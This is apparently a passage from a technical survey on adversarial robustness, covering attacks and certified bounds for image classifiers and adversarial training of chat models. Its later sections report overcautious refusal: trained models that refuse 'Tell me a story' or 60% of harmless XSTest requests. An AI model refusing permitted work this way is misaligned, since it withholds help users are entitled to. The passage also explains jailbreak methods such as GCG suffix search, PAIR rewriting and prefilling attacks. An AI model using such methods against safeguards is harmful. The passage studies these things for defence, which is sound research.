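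Two of the attacks are versions of APGD. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the DLR loss to target the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. APGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image so far. A third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

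Using two losses guards against a simple form of masking, in which very large scores shrink the gradient of cross-entropy to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy that kept 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy but only 41.2% under the targeted version. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the cross-entropy attack much more effective.

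The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so misleading gradients can't affect it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed it for an attacker who can only send images to the network and read the class scores. It picks a random square in the image, changes the pixels inside it by the maximum the budget allows, and keeps the change if it brings the network closer to an error. AutoAttack repeats this for up to 5,000 queries per image.

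A black-box attack may look out of place in a white-box test, since the attacker already has the weights. But the weights don't help an attacker whose method of using them fails. The following results, all from Croce and Hein, compare Square Attack with the best of the three gradient attacks on each network:

| Network | Best gradient attack | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
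| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| A 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack is much weaker than the gradient attacks and hardly affects the combined result. On their MNIST network it is the strongest of the four, so the reversal can occur even after multi-step min-max training. The defence by Xiao and colleagues, with a reported accuracy of 52.4%, loses most of its apparent robustness to an attacker who knows nothing about the weights. Djilani and Ghamizi caution that Square Attack's performance varies considerably with the architecture and dataset, so a failed Square Attack doesn't rule out gradient masking.

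Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components, and all but one had lower accuracy than their developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. Many of the developers had tested with PGD, so the usual white-box test at the time often gave an accuracy far above the worst case.

AutoAttack is still commonly used. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it for its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks.

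### How much the standard test still misses

Later attacks have usually found slightly more errors than AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that selects and combines attacks automatically. On 45 leading networks from RobustBench, the program's combinations did at least as well as existing ones on all but one, and on 29 they gave the lowest accuracy known at the time.

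PGD can get stuck at a point inside the budget from which every small step lowers the loss. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an attack that temporarily lets the search leave the allowed set. In each cycle of 30 steps, the first 10 may exceed the budget by the current step size, after which the attack pulls the search back. The attack always clips an image to the original budget before testing whether it fools the network, so every success is a valid adversarial example.

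The attack found more errors than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 robust networks, with about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. AutoAttack took about 115 hours on one processor to test the top CIFAR-10 network. The new attack was only slightly stronger, however. It lowered that network's accuracy from 73.71% to 73.59%, a difference of 12 images out of 10,000.

Pan and colleagues tested whether AutoAttack's failures were due to chance. For one network, they took 18 images that only the new attack had changed successfully and reran AutoAttack on each with 100 different random seeds. It failed with every seed on 10 of them. A set of four diverse attacks can therefore miss the same error repeatedly.

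For leading networks, good attacks give similar results, which suggests that the measured accuracy is close to the true one. This isn't proof, because all of these attacks could miss the same changes.

### Certified bounds

A proof of robustness has to cover every allowed change to the input, including those no attack has tried. Most methods do this by computing conservative bounds.

Interval propagation tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Suppose an input value x can be anything from −1 to 1. Two hidden units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the margin of the true class is 1.5 minus their sum. Each unit can take any value from 0 to 1, so interval propagation gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 on the margin. The true minimum is 0.5, because x can't be positive and negative at the same time, so only one unit can be above 0.

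Convex relaxation keeps some of the connection between the units. It replaces each ReLU with a triangle that contains its graph. Over this interval, ReLU(x) never exceeds the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 0.5. With the logistic loss, the three-part inequality looks like this:

| Calculation | Lowest margin | Loss |
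|---|---|---|
| An attack that stops at x = 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Bound from convex relaxation | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Bound from interval propagation | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The convex bound is below ln 2, or about 0.69, so it proves that no allowed change to the image can cause an error. The interval bound does not prove this, although the image is equally safe.

Convex relaxation is exact in this example but usually isn't. The triangle also contains outputs that a ReLU can't produce, such as any positive value up to 0.5 when x is 0, and these errors build up from layer to layer. Interval propagation needs only about as much computation as two forward passes, while a tight relaxation may require solving a large optimisation problem for each image. A single valid proof is enough, so a tester can try the fastest method first and use a slower one only if it fails.

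On an ordinary network the bounds are usually too loose to be useful, because the intervals widen from layer to layer. Developers therefore train networks to have small certified bounds. This training minimises an upper bound on the true maximum loss, whereas ordinary adversarial training minimises the loss an attack finds, which is at or below that maximum. Weakening an attack can't lower the certified bound, so gradient masking is impossible. But the training also penalises the network for high losses that exist only in the approximation, which can greatly reduce clean accuracy.

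On MNIST, the resulting guarantees are close to measured accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a 2020 network by Zhang and colleagues, trained for certification at a budget of 0.3. Its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between those figures, which are 0.64 points apart. Under the best gradient attack alone, accuracy was 94.88%. Square Attack therefore found nearly a full point of errors that the gradient attacks had missed, but accuracy stayed above the certified figure.

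Larger colour images are much harder to certify. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, De Palma and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of about 35% in 2024, with clean accuracy of about 53%. The best adversarially trained network has about 74% accuracy under attack and 94% on clean images, but no comparable guarantee. The gap between 35% and 74% mostly reflects how much accuracy a developer currently has to give up to get a proof. It doesn't measure how much the attacks overestimate robustness, because the two figures come from different networks.

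### Changes outside the perturbation set

Even an exact maximum would cover only the changes that S allows. The developer chooses S, but a real attacker can go outside it, most simply by using a larger budget. A different kind of change can also succeed. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other measures of distance.

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network shows how closely a defence can fit its perturbation set. They found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters scale each pixel and set values below a threshold to zero. If a pixel is more than ε = 0.3 below the threshold, no allowed change can affect the filter's output. This works well for handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all close to black or white, but an attacker who may change a few pixels by more than 0.3 can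 cross the threshold.

They also report good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size up to 4.5, which is large enough to confuse people. PGD may have overestimated this robustness. Pixels far below the threshold have zero gradient, so PGD cannot detect when a larger change to them would help. Resistance to changes outside S therefore needs a separate test, preferably including an attack that doesn't use gradients.

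Developers can enlarge S to include changes bounded in any of several norms. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, by Maini, Wong and Kolter, does this on CIFAR-10 by allowing any change with an ℓ∞ norm of up to 0.03, an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5 or an ℓ1 norm of up to 12. None of these sets contains the others. Moving every value by 0.03 breaks the ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits, while moving a single value by 0.5 breaks only the ℓ∞ limit.

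The maximum loss over the combined set is the largest of the three separate maxima. A developer could run a separate attack for each norm and train on the most damaging result. Maini and colleagues instead used a single search that, at each step, tries the best move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. A network trained this way classified 47.0% of images correctly under attacks of all three kinds, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

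Adding more norms still leaves out many changes that people would consider harmless. A small rotation can alter pixels near an edge by far more than 8/255 without changing what the picture shows. An attacker may not need to hide the alteration, either. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues fooled face-recognition systems with printed spectacle frames, whose pixels can take almost any colour. A network's worst-case loss for small pixel changes is a poor predictor of its loss under such an attack, even with a better search within S.

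### New images

Robustness can also differ between the training images and the images the network is given later. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) observed this robust overfitting on several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Robust accuracy on test images often declined late in training, even as it kept rising on the training images.

The training attack still works properly, unlike in catastrophic overfitting. The network has learned to resist the attack on its training images, but part of that resistance doesn't carry over to other images. A stronger training attack may not help, but more training images often do.

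Stopping training early also helps. Rice and colleagues argued that it matches nearly all the gains claimed for later training methods over PGD training. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests give some support for this, with 53.4% robust accuracy for Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network, 53.1% for TRADES and 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. But the early-stopped network is larger than the other two, so early stopping may not explain the whole difference. Rice and colleagues had reported 58% for their network, so a method can fix one source of error while the test still has another.

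With very few training images, min-max training can make a network less robust than ordinary training does. In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) proved this for linear classifiers and attacks that weaken the informative part of the input.

A simplified example shows the cause. Suppose one feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the attacker can move it by 0.5. Many other features are noise. If they outnumber the training images, some combination of them will separate those images by chance, say with a margin of 1. A max-margin classifier weights the real feature and the noise combination in proportion to their margins. In ordinary training, both margins are 1, so the weights are equal. In min-max training, the attack reduces the real feature's margin to 0.5 but leaves the noise combination's margin at 1, so the real feature gets half as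 much weight as the noise combination.

On new images, the noise combination does not predict the label. If the combination's standard deviation is 0.5, the error rate under attack is about 16% after ordinary training and 31% after min-max training. The attack in this example is exact, so a poor inner maximisation cannot explain the failure. With enough training images, the noise can no longer separate the classes by chance, and the classifier has to rely on the real feature.

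Clarysse and colleagues saw the same effect in image experiments with visible attacks, such as masking part of an object. Min-max training against small pixel changes produced large gains on CIFAR-10, so their result doesn't mean that such training usually backfires. A developer who has little data and faces an attacker who can hide the informative part of an image should still compare the min-max trained network with an ordinary one, using the same attack and held-out images for both.

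## Adversarial training of language models

An attacker can change a pixel value by any small amount, but can't change text this way. A language model takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, but a step along it almost never ends at the embedding of another token, so there is almost never a text that would produce the result.

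The inner maximisation therefore becomes a search over strings of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker who may add ten tokens to a prompt can choose from about 10^45 strings. The most common attack in this research is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). At each step it uses the gradient to pick promising replacements for single tokens, runs the model on several hundred of them, and keeps the best. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests, that GCG takes 20 minutes per prompt on one processor to attack a model with 7 billion weights.

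### The objective for a model that should refuse

Most of this research concerns chat models that should refuse harmful requests. An attack that gets such a model to comply is called a jailbreak. Each training example has a harmful prompt x, a safe answer y, such as "Sorry, I can't do that", and a harmful answer ŷ. The attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

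δ* = the δ in S that maximises log p(ŷ | x + δ),

where p(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives to ŷ after the altered prompt. The developer then solves

min over θ of E[ −log p(y | x + δ*) + log p(ŷ | x + δ*) ] + E′[ −log p(y′ | x′) ].

The first term, the toward loss, makes the safe answer more likely. The second, the away loss, makes the harmful answer less likely. The third, the utility loss, is an average over ordinary requests x′ with good answers y′. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that without this term, a model may learn to refuse every request.

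This is not strictly a min-max problem, because the attacker maximises the probability of ŷ while the developer also cares about y and about ordinary requests. The limit of ρ(θ)/ln 2 on the error rate also has no counterpart here because, unlike an image classifier with its fixed list of wrong classes, a language model can word a harmful answer in countless ways, and making one of them unlikely does not rule out the others.

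Another problem is that the away loss keeps falling as p(ŷ) approaches zero. In early experiments it dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off below which further decreases in the loss have almost no effect on training. Mazeika and colleagues had used −log(1 − p(ŷ)), which can't fall below zero, but Xhonneux and colleagues could not use it to train a model that was both robust and useful.

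### Token search during training

HarmBench introduced a training method called R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense). Running GCG from scratch for every update would take far too long, so Mazeika and colleagues kept their attacks from one update to the next, an idea borrowed from free training. They maintained a pool of 180 attacked prompts. For each update, they drew 8 prompts from the pool, improved the attack on each with 5 GCG steps against the current weights, and trained on the results. Every 50 updates, they restarted the attacks on a fifth of the pool to keep them varied. The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight processors.

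Three versions of GCG succeeded against the resulting 7-billion-parameter model 5.9% of the time on average, compared with 30.2% against the next most robust model. The improvement was smaller against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

R2D2 also made the model less useful than the first tests indicated. Common benchmarks leave out the chat template, the formatting that surrounds a user's message in normal use, although the safety tests include it. Xhonneux and colleagues found that, with the template, the model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, the way HarmBench phrases its harmful ones. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when they phrased it politely, so it had partly learned to refuse requests because of their phrasing.

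### Continuous changes to the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), in which the inner attack changes token embeddings instead of choosing tokens from the vocabulary. It uses 10 steps of PGD to move each token's embedding within a small ℓ2 ball. For the models with 7 billion weights, the ball's radius was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding norm. The altered prompts correspond to no text, so resistance to them may not protect against attacks that use real text.

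Adversarial training often protected models, but not against every attack. On 40 HarmBench prompts, CAT lowered GCG's success rate against Mistral 7B from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. A variant called CAPO reduced the success rates of GCG, PAIR and a third attack to zero on the smaller Phi-3-Mini. CAPO needs no utility data, because it compares the model with its original version. At the usual setting, the loss is lowest when the trained model's odds of giving the safe answer over the harmful one under attack are about 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. Higher odds raise the loss, which discourages extreme refusal.

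These gains depend on the attack. Training another small model, Gemma, with the same loss but no attack lowered GCG's success by only 2.5 points. Training Gemma with one attack step worked about as well as with ten, but Xhonneux and colleagues tested this only with GCG. A multi-step embedding attack would be a better test of whether one-step training had collapsed, as has been seen with images.

By their count, one attack takes 2,570 forward and backward passes in R2D2 and 20 in CAT or CAPO, and R2D2 training as a whole takes 299 times as many passes as CAPO. That ratio assumes 2,000 R2D2 updates with 32 attacked prompts each. With the 500 updates and 8 prompts that Mazeika and colleagues describe, it would be about 19. Pass counts also don't reflect that a processor can test many GCG candidates at once. *MixAT* (2025), which develops a later training method, lists costs equivalent to 128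 processor-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on models of the same size. Continuous training therefore takes much less computation than R2D2, but the factor is closer to ten than to 300.

### Changes to internal activations

The inner attack can also change activations, the values inside the network. This is called latent adversarial training (LAT). In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used LAT for cases where the developer has no example of an input that causes the failure. They hoped that internal layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so that one change to the activations could stand for many different inputs. They used it to remove trojans, which are hidden triggers planted during training, and to defend against kinds of attack left out of training.

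Their attacker tries to raise the loss on the desired answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an attacker that steers the model towards a particular harmful answer. This attacker runs PGD on four evenly spaced layers, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each, and changes only the activations at the prompt's tokens. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's answer.

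| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training, no attack | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| With embedding and activation attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounted for much of the improvement against prefilling and GCG, but it made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. On an older Llama model, the full method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer processor-hours.

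The trained Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of the harmless requests that Sheshadri and colleagues tried. But *MixAT* reports that the released version answered only 63.6% of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, which are designed to reveal unnecessary refusals. A low refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requests the developers used.

### Mixing rephrasings with continuous changes

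MixAT combines the two kinds of attack. On about half the batches, it first replaces the harmful prompt with a persuasive rephrasing, and it always adds an embedding attack on top. Its perturbation set is

S(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ is a rephrasing of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }.

CAT covers one small ball around the original prompt, whereas MixAT covers a small ball around each of many real texts.

MixAT's developers tested each model with seven kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests, and counted a prompt as broken if any of them worked, much as AutoAttack does for images. In the table, "broken" is the share of the 40 harmful prompts that were broken, and "answered" is the share of XSTest requests that the model answered. They retrained the CAT and LAT models themselves.

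| Training | Zephyr 7B broken | Answered | Llama 3 8B broken | Answered | Qwen2.5 14B broken | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.2% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| LAT | 97.5% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 84.4% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Rephrasings only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
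| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15.0% | 47.6% | 5.0% | 46.8% |

The earlier methods look much weaker here than in their own tests, because different attacks succeed on different prompts. MixAT is far more robust. It also beat a version that alternated between rephrasings and embedding attacks without combining them. Attacks on that version succeeded for 22.5% of prompts on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3.

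The robustness came with many needless refusals. MixAT's Llama 3 model refused 60% of the harmless requests, while the released LAT model refused 36%, but attacks succeeded against it on 40% of the prompts. *MixAT* claims the best balance between robustness and usefulness, but whether that holds for Llama 3 depends on how much a developer minds refusals. The test also used only 40 prompts, so a figure of 15% means 6 prompts and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 29%.

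Training on attacks computed in advance against the original model gave much less protection. On Llama 3, attacks then succeeded on 52.5% of prompts instead of 25%. As with images, the training attacks have to be computed against the current weights. MixAT took 8 processor-hours on Zephyr, less than CAT because it needed fewer updates. Adding GCG to a tenth of the training mix made training take nearly eight times as long.

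### Whether the worst-case bound carries over

The proof that no attacker can exceed the white-box maximum assumes that S contains every change the attacker can make. For continuous training, S would have to contain the embeddings of every prompt a text attacker could submit.

A small ball around one prompt fails this test. Two embeddings of length 1 that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 apart, so a ball of radius 0.075 around one is far from the other. The ball also leaves out prompts with added tokens, because moving the embeddings of a 20-token prompt never produces a 30-token prompt, however large the ball is. MixAT covers more texts, but only those near its rephrasings.

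A developer could bound the loss from any text attack up to a chosen length by adding blank positions to the prompt and letting every embedding move without limit, but the bound would be too high to be useful. The set of allowed inputs would contain every text up to that length, so no such text could cause a loss above the set's maximum. But when Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the embedding attack, it broke all their models, including the adversarially trained ones.

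Containment is more practical when the attacker may only swap words for synonyms. Some methods for text classifiers let each word's embedding move within the convex hull of its synonyms' embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The hull includes every synonym, so the exact maximum loss over it is an upper bound on the loss any attacker can cause by swapping synonyms from the same list. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, by Raina, Tan and colleagues, reports small gains from one such method, ASCC, which raised accuracy on film reviews by 2 to 7 points under three attacks and lowered it by 3 under a fourth. One of these attacks changes individual characters, which a list of synonyms doesn't cover.

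Adversarial training on real tokens can guarantee robustness only to the token changes it covers, even if the search for attacks is perfect. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained text classifiers against GCG suffixes, which are tokens added to the end of the input. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text, but no model reliably resisted tokens added at the beginning.

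The length of the attacker's suffix also matters. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a defence that deletes the last two tokens of every input. This removes any two-token suffix, but if the attacker adds only one token, the defence also deletes a token of the original text. A guarantee therefore has to hold for every suffix length up to the stated limit. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and practical evidence from Fu and colleagues (2025) that training on short suffixes also protects against longer ones, whose length grows with the square of the training length.

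Containment can't explain why training against small changes to embeddings gives any protection against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain this using the theory of how models learn from examples in their prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value they give fits a sample of only four models. So far, researchers have measured robustness to text attacks only for particular models and attacks. Attacks adapted to a particular defence have since broken many defences that looked strong when published.

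### Text classifiers that only look robust

Even the measurements can mislead if a model is badly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Suppose a classifier gives two classes the scores 2 and 0, and changing a word lowers the first score to 1. The probability of the first class falls from 0.88 to 0.73, so the attacker learns that the change helped. If the developer multiplies all scores by ten, the predictions stay the same, but changing the word now moves the probability only from almost exactly 1 to 0.99995, and the attacker can barely detect the progress. Very large scores mask the gradients of image classifiers in the same way, and they also hinder attacks that use only the output probabilities.

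Raina and colleagues showed the effect on film reviews. A word-swapping attack called TextFooler reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 17.8%, but only to 54.4% after they made the classifier overconfident by rescaling its scores. The attacker can get around this by rescaling the scores again so that the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples, searching for attacks on this rescaled copy, and submitting them to the overconfident model. This brought accuracy back to 17.8%.

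Training can produce the same illusion by accident. DDi, Latorre and colleagues' correction to the update in min-max training, seemed to raise accuracy to 56.5% on this task, but calibration reduced that to 18.4%. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises the gradients. They also found a modest but real improvement from dividing the scores by 200 during training, which makes the network learn scores that are further apart. This raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, even after calibration.

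### Model size and the costs of attack and defence

Larger language models are not reliably more robust. In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion weights. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) finds the same for seven models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and also finds that the ranking of models depends on how researchers judge success. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the benefit of size varies between attacks, although more computation reliably helps the attacker.

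Howe and colleagues studied the widest range of model sizes, from 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights. Before adversarial training, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest film-review classifier but less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. But for spam detection, GCG did better against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

They then trained the classifiers in rounds, adding 200 new attacked examples each time. On several tasks, five rounds lowered attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that their total computation was higher.

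Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on the spam task as the developer trains for longer. At every model size, when the developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep the same success rate. If the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the developer's, for example, doubling the training would raise it by only 41%. However, the attacker has to repeat this computation for every input, while the developer trains the model once.

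Larger models shifted the balance of computation in the developer's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation than defending it. None of the models they tested had reached that point, and the developer fared worse against attacks not used in training. They also note that GCG is an inefficient way to find training examples, so using continuous attacks instead might reduce the computation needed for defence.
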